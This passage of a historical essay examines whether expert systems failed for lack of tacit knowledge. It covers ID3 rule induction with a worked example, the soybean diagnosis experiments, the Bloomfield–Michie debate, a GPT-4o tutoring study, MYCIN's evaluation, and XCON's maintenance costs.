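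Deletion has a modern counterpart too. Isak Engdahl's Lund University dissertation, *Pixels and Weights*, draws on laboratory ethnography of computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with images. One of his studies follows scientists adapting a model that others trained to local conditions. They have to coordinate expertise and effort to rebuild it for their own use, and Engdahl argues that talk of autonomous machines hides this collective work. Anthropologists' own labour can disappear in the same way. Matt Artz's 2026 conference paper, *When Knowledge Becomes Infrastructure*, describes two years of building AI tools for anthropological research and concludes that once anthropological knowledge is successfully built into such a tool, nobody sees it as work any longer. Forsythe had already made a similar complaint in an essay on ethnography as invisible work, whose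 title, "It's Just a Matter of Common Sense", is the kind of remark that hides a skill.

Her method may need more adjustment than her findings. In an expert system, an engineer's assumption usually ended up in a rule or a menu, where Forsythe could find it and ask who had put it there. When a program learns from data, an assumption may enter through the choice of examples, without any engineer writing it down. *The practices and politics of machine learning*, Francis Lee's guide for researchers who study such systems, therefore directs them to look at routine steps and ask, for example, how assumptions about time get into the data. *Towards a mechanological and transductive anthropology*, a 2026 paper by Buono and Coupaye based on ethnography in an AI laboratory, goes further. They reached an impasse with conventional methods and propose that anthropologists study how the machine-learning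 system operates as well as what it does.

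## Can a machine learn from an expert's examples what the expert cannot say?

Collins and Forsythe both criticised expert systems whose builders relied on what experts told them. Some engineers agreed that experts cannot fully explain themselves, but thought rule induction could avoid the problem, because a program could learn from experts' decisions instead of their explanations. These engineers and the sociologists disagreed about whether a machine could recover the missing knowledge from examples.

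Donald Michie, who by then directed research at the Turing Institute in Glasgow, argued for having machines learn from examples in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1985). He thought nearly ten years of knowledge engineering had produced at most ten expert systems that were earning money. Tests in his Edinburgh laboratory, for which he gave no figures, had convinced him that the more complex a skill is, the less of it an expert can put into words. Yet experts pass their skills on to apprentices, mostly by showing them a carefully ordered series of examples. Michie wanted a program that could learn the same way.

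### How ID3 builds a decision tree

The best-known program of this kind was ID3. The Australian computer scientist Ross Quinlan began it at Stanford in 1978 as an answer to an exercise Michie had set his class. Quinlan based it on an algorithm from the 1960s by the psychologist Earl Hunt.

ID3 works from a table in which each row is a case that somebody has already decided. The last column holds the decisions, and the other columns hold attributes of the cases. The program turns the table into a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in a decision. Every path through the tree is an if-then rule.

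A small table in TechTarget's *Simple data mining examples and datasets* will serve as an example. It lists 14 days with their outlook, temperature, humidity and wind, and whether people played a game outdoors. Suppose that a groundsman made the decisions, and that he allowed play on nine days and refused it on five. ID3 first measures how uncertain the decision is before anyone asks a question. If *p* is the share of days with play, the uncertainty is

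*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

This is 0 when all the decisions are the same and 1 when they are evenly split. For nine days out of 14 it is 0.94. The program then works out how much each attribute would reduce the uncertainty. Splitting the days by outlook gives three groups:

| Outlook | Play | No play | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 2 | 3 | 0.97 |
| Overcast | 4 | 0 | 0 |
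| Rainy | 3 | 2 | 0.97 |

The information gain of an attribute is the original uncertainty minus the average uncertainty of the groups, weighted by their size:

gain = *H* − Σ (*nᵥ* / *n*) *Hᵥ*,

where *n* is the number of cases, *nᵥ* the number in group *v*, and *Hᵥ* the uncertainty in that group. The weighted average for outlook is 0.69, so the gain is 0.25. Humidity gains 0.15, wind 0.05 and temperature 0.03. ID3 therefore puts outlook at the top of the tree and repeats the calculation within each group that is still mixed. On sunny days humidity separates the decisions perfectly, and on rainy days wind does. The finished tree allows play if the day is overcast, sunny with normal humidity, or rainy without wind. It gets all 14 days right and never uses temperature. The groundsman did not have to explain anything.

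When the collection of cases is large, ID3 builds its first tree from a small sample and tests it on the rest. It then adds the misclassified cases to the sample, discards the tree and builds a new one.

Quinlan tried the method on a chess ending in which one side has a king and rook and the other a king and knight. The program had to tell whether the side with the rook could force checkmate or the capture of the knight within two of its own moves. Masters can take half a minute over such a position and occasionally get it wrong. ID3 took 34 seconds to build a tree with 84 tests from 715 positions. Quinlan's best conventional program for the task had taken him months to write, was no more accurate than the tree, and ran at a fifth of the speed.

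The 34 seconds did not include devising the 49 attributes that described each position, which Michie acknowledged was a human contribution. He also reported that a chess master who looked at the tree found it "a total blackout". This worried him, because he expected people to want such programs for nuclear power stations and missile warning systems. His remedy was to split a large problem into small ones, each with its own readable tree. Willard, a program for forecasting severe thunderstorms, had 30 such modules, built from about 140 examples out of a possible nine million situations. Michie wrote that it compared favourably with the official American forecasters over a number of test cases.

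### The soybean experiments

The result that engineers cited most often concerned soybeans. Ryszard Michalski's group at the University of Illinois first published it in *An Application of Variable-Valued Logic to Inductive Learning of Plant Disease Diagnostic Rules* (Michalski, Chilausky and Jacobsen, 1976). The group obtained one set of rules by questioning Jacobsen, a plant pathologist who specialised in soybean diseases. It obtained another by giving an induction program descriptions of 307 diseased plants, each with 35 attributes and a confirmed diagnosis. Unlike ID3, the program started from one case of a disease and widened the description to cover more cases while excluding other diseases.

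By Michie's account, the two sets of rules then diagnosed 376 new plants, covering 19 diseases. Jacobsen's rules were right 83 per cent of the time, and the induced rules more than 99 per cent, with one plant wrong. Jacobsen revised his rules with the computer's help and reached 93 per cent, then adopted the machine's rules as his own reference.

Michalski and Chilausky published a second comparison in 1980, with different figures. Michalski, Davis and colleagues, in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, gave the results for 340 plants in 1983:

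| | Expert's rules | Induced rules |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct diagnosis somewhere on the list | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diagnoses listed | 2.90 | 2.64 |

Part of the difference comes from the cases. The public copy of the data, *Large Soybean Database* (Michalski and Chilausky, 1988), covers 19 diseases, but according to its catalogue entry, earlier work had used only the first 15. Leaving out four diseases would explain why the number of test plants fell from 376 to 340. The scoring also matters, because the later system could list several diagnoses for one plant. The 83 per cent for Jacobsen's rules lies between the two later scores for expert rules, so the first experiment may have treated second choices differently, or the rules may have changed. The induced rules scored higher under every method of counting,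 but their lead was 26 percentage points for the first diagnosis and only 3 for the whole list. The difference would have mattered much more to a farmer who wanted a single answer than to a pathologist who wanted a shortlist.

Plant pathologists supplied the correct answers in both experiments, so the results showed only that the induced rules diagnosed soybeans better than the rules an expert could state, not better than the expert. This is still important for the dispute over tacit knowledge, because the pathologists' decisions contained something that their explanations left out, and a program recovered enough of it to diagnose new plants.

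However, the comparison was not entirely fair to the expert. For the later system, Michalski and colleagues assumed that essential symptoms counted for 80 per cent of every expert-derived rule and confirming symptoms for 20 per cent, whatever the disease. Part of the expert's lower score may therefore have come from how they wrote down his knowledge.

The induced rules also depended on which diseases were in the collection. A pathologist would describe purple seed stain as a disease that turns the seeds purple, usually in September or October. The induced rule could be met by either of two sets of signs. One included purple seeds, but the other required only normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size. The second set may have been enough to distinguish purple seed stain from the other diseases in the study, but it would also fit any new disease that discoloured the seeds without changing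 their size or affecting the leaves.

Errors in the data are another difficulty. In *Soybean data explanation*, Bloedorn (1992) passed on notes by Marion Edwards, a researcher who had tried to repeat the analysis with the public data. She found 144 plants recorded as having a normal stem and also as having fallen over, but removing the contradictions made little difference to her results. She could not reproduce the published results for the expert's rules, even simple ones, and concluded that her data were not the original data.

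A conflict Edwards found over a disease called phyllosticta leaf spot matters more for rule induction. The expert's rule required normal or high rainfall, while the induced rule required normal or low rainfall. In the public data, all ten test plants with the disease had normal or low rainfall, but in another file from Michalski's group, all 17 had normal or high rainfall. She could not tell which was correct. If somebody had recorded the rainfall wrongly throughout the public data, a program would have learned the mistake and still scored well on test cases that contained it, leaving the expert's disagreement as the only warning.

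### The argument over Expert-Ease

*The Knowledge Engineering Review* published a dispute about rule induction in 1986 and 1987. Brian Bloomfield, a sociologist at the Open University, began it with a study of Expert-Ease, a personal computer program that derived decision trees and could handle up to 31 attributes and about 300 examples. His paper, *Capturing expertise by rule induction*, raised seven questions about the program. Michie and Ivan Bratko, a computer scientist in Ljubljana, wrote a joint reply.

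Michie declared that he was a director of Intelligent Terminals, the company that developed and sold Expert-Ease. The soybean figures came from a different group using a different algorithm, so his interest in the company does not cast doubt on them. But they are also weak evidence of how well a customer would do with Expert-Ease.

Bloomfield first objected that a useful set of examples has to cover the whole range of an expert's work, and he asked why people who cannot explain their expertise should be any better at choosing examples that contain it. Bratko and Michie, in *Some comments on rule induction*, answered that experts' ability to do this was "a regular empirical finding" and cited the figures of 83 and 99 per cent. Bloomfield, in *More comments on rule induction*, called it a theoretical supposition. He also mentioned John Roycroft, an expert on chess endings who had spent 18 months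 at Michie's own institute and had found supplying examples "traumatic".

Bratko and Michie have the stronger argument in a field like plant disease. The soybean experiments showed that people can be much better at deciding a case than at explaining the decision. But farms had supplied the sick plants, so the pathologists did not have to invent a set that covered every disease. Roycroft's difficulty is a single anecdote, but it suggests that the task is harder for an expert who has to think up the cases himself. Using records of past cases avoids that problem but leaves out anything that has not happened yet.

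Bloomfield's next objection concerned the attributes, which he considered perhaps the most crucial input. He borrowed an example from the researcher John Fox, in which every patient in a set of medical records has a different age. Age then separates the diagnoses perfectly, even if it has nothing to do with the disease. Similarly, if the groundsman's table had a column for the date, each day would form its own group with no uncertainty left. The gain would be 0.94, the highest possible, so ID3 would choose the date first. The resulting tree would be useless on any other day. Quinlan later changed his measure to penalise attributes with many values.

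Bratko and Michie replied that no other method guarantees the right attributes either, and that newer induction programs reliably discarded irrelevant ones if they had enough examples. They added that such programs help experts see where an attribute is missing. If two cases have the same value for every attribute but different decisions, either the table lacks an attribute that distinguishes them or one decision is a mistake. Bloomfield objected that the expert might resolve the contradiction by adding any attribute that happened to separate the two cases. To know whether that attribute was relevant, the expert would have to think hard about reasons, and rule induction was supposed to save that time.

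The contradictions are more useful than Bloomfield allowed, because they give the expert a narrow question to answer, as TEIRESIAS did when it traced an error to a missing rule. But a table can lack an important attribute without containing any contradiction. If the groundsman actually decides by how soft the grass feels under his boots, ID3's tree still fits all 14 days, and its output gives no reason to ask him about the grass. Tables are especially likely to omit the routine work that Forsythe said engineers delete from their accounts. A table of prescriptions would have no column for the pharmacist's call to the ward about the scales unless somebody already knew that the call mattered.

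Bloomfield also asked what happens when a user meets a case that does not quite fit the table. Citing the anthropologist Mary Douglas, he argued that people tend to see ambiguous things as fitting the pattern they expect. So one user might force an odd case into the nearest category, and another might treat it as an exception. He concluded that people with too little expertise should use induced rules only with caution, which is close to Collins's view that expert systems are tools for experts. Bratko and Michie did not answer this objection. The soybean researchers had reduced the problem by choosing signs that a grower could judge without training or a microscope, but this left out signs that only a specialist could recognise.

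### Points on a line

In his best-known example, Bloomfield gave Expert-Ease the coordinates of ten points on a graph and told it whether each was on the line *Y* = *X*. The points (1, 1), (3, 3), (6, 6) and (10, 10) were on the line, and (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1), (5, 1), (6, 7) and (8, 9) were not. A person soon sees that the two coordinates have to be equal, but the program divided the graph into areas of "yes" and areas of "no".

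Working through the same points by hand with information gain, and cutting each coordinate at whatever threshold gains most, produces areas like these:

| *Y* | *X* | On the line? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Any | Yes |
| 7 to 9 | Any | No |
| 2 to 6 | Any | Yes |
| 0 or 1 | Any, except at (1, 1) | No |

The tree classifies all ten points correctly, but it wrongly places (0, 5) on the line and (8, 8) off it. Two first cuts also tie for the highest gain, and choosing the other gives slightly different areas. Bloomfield noted that more examples would make the areas smaller and the answers more accurate. The program would still not find the rule, because its tests compared a coordinate with a number and never with the other coordinate.

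Bratko and Michie called this the "familiar fact" that a rule cannot exceed the power of the language it is written in. The limit also applies to rules that people write by hand. If someone adds a column stating whether *X* equals *Y*, the program finds the correct rule at once, but whoever adds that column has already solved the problem. Bloomfield answered that some languages are more powerful than others, and that an interviewer can record causes and reasons that a table of examples does not contain.

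Both sides were right about the line, because people and the program each do part of the work. The program is good at finding which combination of attributes predicts a decision, once people have supplied attributes that allow a simple answer. In a field with a long tradition of description, such as plant pathology, earlier specialists have already identified many of those attributes, such as whether a leaf spot has a yellow halo.

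### What kind of knowledge an induced rule is

Bloomfield's most general question was whether an induced rule records an expert's own reasoning or merely reproduces the results. An expert may find a rule plausible without using it or having good grounds to believe it. He contrasted such rules with Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which relates the numbers of corners, edges and faces:

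*V* − *E* + *F* = 2.

For a cube, corners − edges + faces = 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Expert-Ease could not have found this formula from a table of solids. Mathematicians also have proofs that explain why the formula holds, but no comparable proof supports a rule that a program derives from incomplete examples.

Bloomfield complained that Bratko and Michie had answered only three of his seven concerns, and this was one they left unanswered. For many purposes it does not matter whether the expert reasons the way the rules do. Jacobsen adopted rules he had not written because they diagnosed soybean diseases better than his own did. This was sensible if, as Clancey argued, a knowledge base is a model of its subject and not a copy of what is in someone's head. The lack of reasons matters more when conditions change or mistakes are serious. Bloomfield recommended considering how serious errors would be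 before using rule induction, and Michie, who feared unreadable programs in nuclear power stations, recognised the danger too.

In his reply, Bloomfield denied having suggested that hand-written rules give better results. But he argued that interviewing "rests on firmer epistemological ground", since a knowledge engineer can act as an apprentice and absorb some of the expert's culture. He supported this by arguing that no rule can specify its own application. This explains why users of induced rules also need background knowledge, but it does not show that interviews produce more accurate rules, and in the soybean experiments they produced less accurate ones. Bloomfield could reasonably answer that one crop is not a general test. Bratko and Michie's statement that induction had done far better "in many cases" also leaves open how often it had failed.

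### Learning from tutors' replies

By 2026, engineers no longer had to put every example into a table. A language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, can read examples written in ordinary prose and describe the pattern it finds in the same form. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) used a language model to test whether experts' behaviour is a better source of guidance than their explanations.

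The subject was mathematics tutoring for children in the first five years of school. An earlier team had collected 700 short online conversations, each ending with a pupil's mistake, along with a novice tutor's original reply and a second reply by an expert teacher to each mistake. The team had also interviewed four expert tutors and turned their explanations into a three-step framework: identify the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind the strategy.

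Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, 320 of the conversations with both replies and asked it to extract the expert teachers' thinking. It produced a list of steps, eight in the version they later showed to people. For comparison, they also had it write one set of guidance without seeing any conversations, and another based on the conversations but limited to three steps.

In the first study, GPT-4o replied to 122 new mistakes using each kind of guidance in turn, and also scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. Replies based on guidance drawn freely from the conversations scored an average of 0.246 points higher than those based on the experts' framework. Forcing the guidance into three steps lowered the score by 0.093.

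The second study tested people with no experience of tutoring mathematics, whom the researchers recruited online. They began with 100 in each of five groups and excluded those who failed an attention check or ignored the instructions. Each remaining participant saw three worked examples and then replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored these replies for usefulness and caring, and the researchers compared them with an expert's reply to the same mistake:

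| Guidance | Participants | Points behind the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.843 |
| Framework from expert interviews | 87 | 0.429 |
| GPT-4o, without conversations | 85 | 0.482 |
| GPT-4o, from conversations, in three steps | 94 | 0.463 |
| GPT-4o, from conversations, in any form | 91 | −0.088 |

The last group did about as well as the experts. Its gap was 0.517 points smaller than that of the group with the experts' framework.

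The clearest improvement was in caring, where these two groups differed by 0.818 points. The difference in usefulness was too small to distinguish from chance. Caring improved because the second of GPT-4o's eight steps was to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and the last was to end with encouragement. In the experts' framework, encouragement was only one item in a long list of options. About 60 per cent of the replies from the group with the eight steps opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try".

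Because GPT-4o did the scoring, Cho and colleagues asked eight people with tutoring experience to rate 40 of the replies without knowing where they came from. The tutors' average ratings and GPT-4o's put the replies in a broadly similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.707 (1 would be perfect agreement). Agreement was stronger for caring (0.787) than for usefulness (0.541), so GPT-4o's scores are a weaker guide to whether a reply helps a child with the mathematics than to whether it is kind. GPT-4o also gave its own replies, written without any guidance, almost the same average score as the experts' replies. Models from two other companies gave broadly similar results. No child saw any of the new replies, so nobody knows whether they would help a pupil learn.

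Cho and colleagues conclude that their results support Polanyi's claim that we know more than we can tell. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the conversations were useful. In the first study, a college's web page of tips for tutors in any subject led to overall scores that were statistically indistinguishable from those of the guidance drawn from conversations. The guidance did better on usefulness, and the web page did better on caring. People had therefore put a good deal of the relevant knowledge into words. The experts' framework may have done poorly because it was a scheme for classifying decisions, and a beginner needs instructions.

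A study of this design also cannot show whether a model has found knowledge that nobody could write down. If the model writes advice that a novice can follow, words can express that advice. Collins would call "Acknowledge the pupil's effort" relational tacit knowledge, which people could state but haven't. The study does show that a model can find such knowledge in experts' behaviour when an interview has failed to bring it out.

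### Whose decisions to learn from

Experts find it hardest to say in interviews how signs combine and how much each one should count, and this is where examples help most. Victor Yu had to invent a scale of tiny certainty factors so that MYCIN would add up small clues as he did. With enough diagnosed cases of meningitis, a program could have estimated those weights and learned that one clue changes the meaning of another.

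But someone still has to judge which decisions are worth copying. Michie described a student, Helmut Braun, who built a program to predict whether the Dow Jones share index would rise, fall or stay level over the next 14 days. Braun trained one version on several years of forecasts by a successful professional and another on what the index had actually done. The first would learn to agree with the forecaster, including his mistakes, while the second could in principle do better than he did. Diagnosis sometimes offers a similar choice of training examples, because a later test may show what the patient really had.

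Some decisions have no later result to check them against. The Pittsburgh team could have asked neurologists to decide what each of a thousand migraine patients most needed to know. A program could have learned those decisions perfectly and still put physiology first and the fear of a brain tumour last. Cho and colleagues faced the same kind of choice when they defined a useful reply. They added a sentence to the earlier team's definition to favour replies that guide pupils to correct themselves over those that simply give the answer. Many teachers would agree with them, but the definition came from the researchers, not from the 320 conversations.

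## Did missing tacit knowledge cause the failures of expert systems?

Expert systems failed in at least three ways. Some gave poor answers, others gave good answers that nobody used, and others worked well but cost too much to keep up to date. Collins and Forsythe were mainly explaining the poor answers, so the collapse of the industry is not in itself evidence for their explanations. A program can fail even if its rules lack nothing. A hospital may ignore a sound program because its wards have no computer terminals, and a company may abandon one because it no longer makes the product that the rules describe.

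### MYCIN's answers

The most careful test of an expert system's answers compared MYCIN with physicians on meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Victor Yu had helped write the program's meningitis rules, and critics could have dismissed the test if the judges had known which advice came from the computer. Yu, Fagan and colleagues therefore hid the source of the advice from the judges in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979).

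A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. Five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident (a doctor in specialist training) and a medical student prescribed drugs from a written summary of each case. They could use any reference book and take as long as they liked. MYCIN worked from the same summaries. Including the treatment the patient had received, each case had ten prescriptions.

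Eight specialists from other institutions then judged the prescriptions. They first wrote down what they would have prescribed, then marked each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. They did not know that one prescriber was a program.

| Prescriber | Ratings of acceptable, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most judges, out of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable infection |
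|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, but it beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, and ten cases are too few to rank them. It is safer to conclude that MYCIN chose drugs for meningitis about as well as specialists did. Its score also reflects disagreement among the judges. For one bacterial infection, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the judges. The other four would have added a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable. Most of the judges approved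 the hospital doctors' treatment in as many cases as they did MYCIN's, but the doctors used more drugs. They prescribed two or three in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one or none would have been enough.

The result is hard to reconcile with the Dreyfus brothers' view that a program built from stated rules performs like a good beginner. It is easier to reconcile with Collins's view, because MYCIN started from a written summary. Somebody had already examined the patient and noticed the findings worth recording, such as a telling rash. The physicians in the test also had only the summaries, so the comparison was fair, but it covered only the choice of a drug from a written description. Yu and colleagues do not say who answered MYCIN's questions from the summaries. Unlike a member of the project, an outside doctor might not have understood the questions as the builders did.

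### Why hospitals did not use it

Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) had written that MYCIN was running in a research setting and needed further evaluation before routine use. The meningitis study provided substantial evidence that its advice was reliable. But Yu and colleagues still did not know whether practising physicians would accept the program, how it would affect their patients, what it would cost or what its legal implications were. These questions went unanswered because MYCIN never entered routine care.

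The practical obstacles were considerable. MYCIN ran on a large computer that many researchers shared. A physician had to type in the case at a terminal, one answer at a time, although most of the facts were already in the patient's paper record.

The reception of ONCOCIN, a later Stanford program that helped doctors manage cancer treatment, suggests how much this mattered. Its screen copied the paper form doctors already filled in on the ward, down to the sketches for marking places on the body. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in their review of the field, *Expert Systems*, report that these features helped considerably in getting doctors to accept the program. However, ONCOCIN's subject was also easier in one respect, because cancer specialists already worked from written treatment protocols, so the comparison cannot show how many doctors would have used MYCIN with a better screen.

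Missing tacit knowledge is a poor explanation for MYCIN's failure. The program gave good advice, and it never reached the wards, where gaps in its rules would have shown up.

### The cost of keeping XCON up to date

XCON, first called R1, did reach daily use. It checked orders for VAX computers at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American manufacturer. A VAX usually had about 90 components, and customers often ordered sets that were incomplete or would not work together. XCON added or replaced parts as needed and drew diagrams of how they fitted together. DEC had failed three times to automate the job before it started the project with John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon University in 1978.

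The prototype DEC tested in early 1980 had about 750 rules and a database of some 4,000 parts. It made mistakes, and DEC nearly cancelled the project three times. Bobrow and colleagues blame this on the term "expert system", which had led people to expect an "instant expert". After more than 50 person-years of work, XCON had about 3,500 rules and was configuring over 97 per cent of VAX-11 orders. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with an accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent, and people reckoned it saved DEC $25 million a year. The page does not explain how they arrived at that sum. Bobrow and colleagues had heard that XCON repaid its development cost every few months.

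The rule base grew by more than 450 rules a year on average between 1980 and 1986, which is over half the size of the prototype. This figure understates the work, because it leaves out old rules that the team rewrote, and Bobrow and colleagues do not say how many of those there were each year. They do say what the team added new rules for:

| Purpose of the added rules | Share |
|---|---|
| Major refinements of the knowledge | Just under 40% |
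| Minor refinements to improve the output | 10% |
| New types of computer | About 35% |
| New tasks, such as laying out cables | About 15% |

About half the additions therefore improved XCON's performance of its original job. The other half extended it to new machines and new tasks, and DEC would have needed those even if the experts had told the engineers everything they knew in 1980. The first half fits the sociologists' account better, since it includes knowledge that the builders had lacked or got wrong. But the team managed to write that knowledge down once it knew what was missing, which makes it relational tacit knowledge in Collins's terms.

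Maintenance remained expensive. DEC could afford it because the savings were so large, but other organisations could not. Bobrow and colleagues describe projects that ended abruptly when the excitement of the prototype had worn off and somebody worked out the cost of developing and maintaining the program.

### How many systems lasted

Counts of working systems vary widely. Mingers and Adlam (1989) searched the literature and found few reports of expert systems in actual use. Yet *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 in use, and 97 per cent of the papers it drew on had appeared since 1986. The survey's later date must explain some of the difference. Published reports are also a poor guide to numbers, because companies may keep a valuable system secret and have little reason to write about one they have dropped.

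*Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) is more informative because it followed the same systems over time. Gill started from a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications and tracked down many of them by telephone. By 1992 most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive. Gill found that the short-lived systems had generally met their technical and economic objectives. They fell out of use mainly because users did not accept them, developers left, nobody managed the change from building to maintenance, or the organisation's priorities shifted.

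This is the strongest evidence that missing knowledge does not explain the whole record, but it has two weaknesses. A system can meet the objectives its builders set and still be unhelpful in cases they did not consider, so "lack of acceptance" may include some of the gaps that Forsythe described. The evidence also lacks a comparison with ordinary business software, much of which companies drop within five years too. Teknowledge, an early expert-systems company, used to end its presentations with a slide stating that knowledge engineering was more than software engineering, and later added "But not much more" to the slide.

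Gill's finding about the departure of developers suggests that knowledge engineers had tacit knowledge of their own about why the rules were as they were and which ones were safe to change. If the rules had contained everything a successor needed, losing the person who wrote them should have done little harm.

Detailed histories show how several causes could combine. Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, reviewed eight systems that they had helped to build at the Finnish company Nokia from 1986 onwards. Four of them had quite different fates:

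| System | Job | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| DXCON | Configuring telephone exchanges | Configured several hundred deliveries; ended around 1997 as that business declined |
| CabCon | Designing cables | Stayed in limited use until 1996; its rules could not produce enough kinds of cable |
| RFT | Designing radio circuits | Design rules proved too hard to maintain; its drawing screen survived |
| MATIAS | Assessing farm loans | Went into production use at a bank; its thousands of rules were hard to check and maintain |

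The builders chose these cases because they considered them successes, so the table cannot show how often expert systems failed. Nurminen and colleagues also summarise a 1996 study of 130 mostly small systems at the chemical company Du Pont. It found that success depended on the importance of the problem, among other things, but did not find that success depended on the problem's difficulty. If missing tacit knowledge had been the main obstacle, one might expect systems for harder problems to have failed more often. However, a problem can be difficult because it has many parts, as XCON's did, without depending much on tacit knowledge.

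### The market that forecasters expected

In 1985 forecasters expected expert systems to become a large industry. One projection reproduced by Gaines put the market for them at $74 million that year and $810 million in 1990. *Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990* (1985), a market research report by INPUT, forecast that spending on expert system applications would rise from $55 million to $455 million over the same period. Estimates of the whole artificial intelligence market in 1985 also differed widely. INPUT valued it at $115 million, while the projection in Gaines's paper put it at $719 million, about half of it for computers.

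Growth was much slower after that. The US Department of Commerce's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* estimated the North American market for such systems at about $350 million in 1993. Systems that companies had developed in-house made up nearly half of that. Four publicly traded vendors lost $106 million between 1988 and 1993 on revenues of $473 million.

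But the same assessment estimated that 70 to 80 per cent of the 500 largest American companies were using some artificial intelligence, and found that vendors' revenues had more than doubled in those years. A company that sells tools can lose money while its customers keep using the systems they built with them. The shortfall of billions is therefore good evidence that the forecasts were wrong, but only weak evidence about the quality of the rules in expert systems.

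Early in 1990 Paul Harmon, who edited a trade newsletter on expert systems, told his readers that the "AI winter", a slump in confidence and sales, was over. He expected 1991 and 1992 to be even better. In 2018 he and other industry veterans met to discuss why expert systems had declined, and the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018) is the transcript. By then Harmon thought that demand had never existed on the scale the companies needed.

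Other speakers disagreed. Douglas Lenat, the founder of Cyc, said the tools were so complicated that customers switched off their best features. Peter Friedland, who had worked at the tool company IntelliCorp, blamed a shortage of exceptional chief executives. Feigenbaum recalled asking the head of Fujitsu's laboratories in Japan, an enthusiast for the technology, what message to take back to America. The answer was "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge." The speakers were describing events from about thirty years earlier, and many had run or founded the companies involved, so the transcript is better evidence of the possible causes than of their relative importance.

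### Telling the causes apart

High prices are the easiest cause to test, and they do not seem to have been the main barrier. INPUT reported in 1985 that software for building expert systems could cost $80,000 and that each user also needed a $30,000 workstation. Cheap tools for personal computers were also sold, and by early 1990 one of them, VP-Expert, cost $249 and had sold some 60,000 copies, a large share of them to schools. Yet *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (Cutter Information Corp., 1990), from Harmon's newsletter, estimated that vendors' income from small tools fell from $11 million in 1988 to $6.5 million in 1989. Over the same year, income from tools for mainframes, the large central computers that companies already ran, doubled to $22 million on about 237 sales, or roughly $93,000 each. These estimates are rough, and Harmon admitted to massaging the data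 until it was consistent, but they suggest that companies would pay a high price for something that worked with their existing computers. Price still hurt particular systems, such as RFT, which at first needed an expensive workstation.

Those mainframe sales support a different explanation, that expert systems fitted badly with companies' other software and daily work. Herb Schorr, who had worked at IBM, said in 2018 that his small company still struggled to connect its programs to its customers' main software. The best test would be to put the same rules into a more convenient program and see whether more people used it. The oil-services company Schlumberger did something similar with the Dipmeter Advisor, which interpreted measurements of the tilt of underground rock. The first version was so slow that it held experts up, so the company rebuilt it in 1983 on a faster machine with a new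 display. The display and controls took up 42 per cent of the program's memory, and the knowledge base took up 22 per cent. But Bobrow and colleagues don't report how much the program was used before and after the change.

If errors came from changes in the subject itself, they should appear after a new product or regulation and become rare when nothing changed. In an extreme case, Xerox engineers spent three months on Darn, a prototype for diagnosing faults in a computer disk system that was consuming 30 to 50 per cent of a repair group's resources. The project then paused for three months. By the time it resumed, Xerox had replaced the disk with a simpler one that technicians could repair by swapping a single circuit board, and the knowledge base was worthless. Changes in the business also ended DXCON and caused half of XCON's growth. But the Australian program Garvan ES-1 kept needing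 major corrections even though its testing equipment stayed the same, so changing products cannot explain all maintenance.

Evidence about liability is much thinner. If fear of lawsuits had kept expert systems out of use, the systems should have done worst where mistakes could injure someone, and there should be records of lawyers or insurers stopping them. Yu and colleagues raised the legal question but reported no such case. According to Nurminen and colleagues, Gill advised companies to recognise the legal implications of their systems, but he did not list liability among the main causes of disuse in his own summary. Fear of lawsuits may have deterred hospitals from trying MYCIN, but nobody has shown that it did.

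Inflated promises would explain a sudden loss of customers and investors even where the programs worked as designed. The forecasts and vendors' losses fit this explanation. Brad Allen, who had worked at the tool company Inference, said in 2018 that government money had given the first companies a distorted picture of the market. Inference's sales reached a million dollars a month almost as soon as its product shipped, but the buyers were organisations trying out a new technology, and many then decided that it was too expensive or that they could do the work themselves. High expectations also nearly ended XCON, which later succeeded. But inflated promises cannot explain why a particular program gave a wrong answer.

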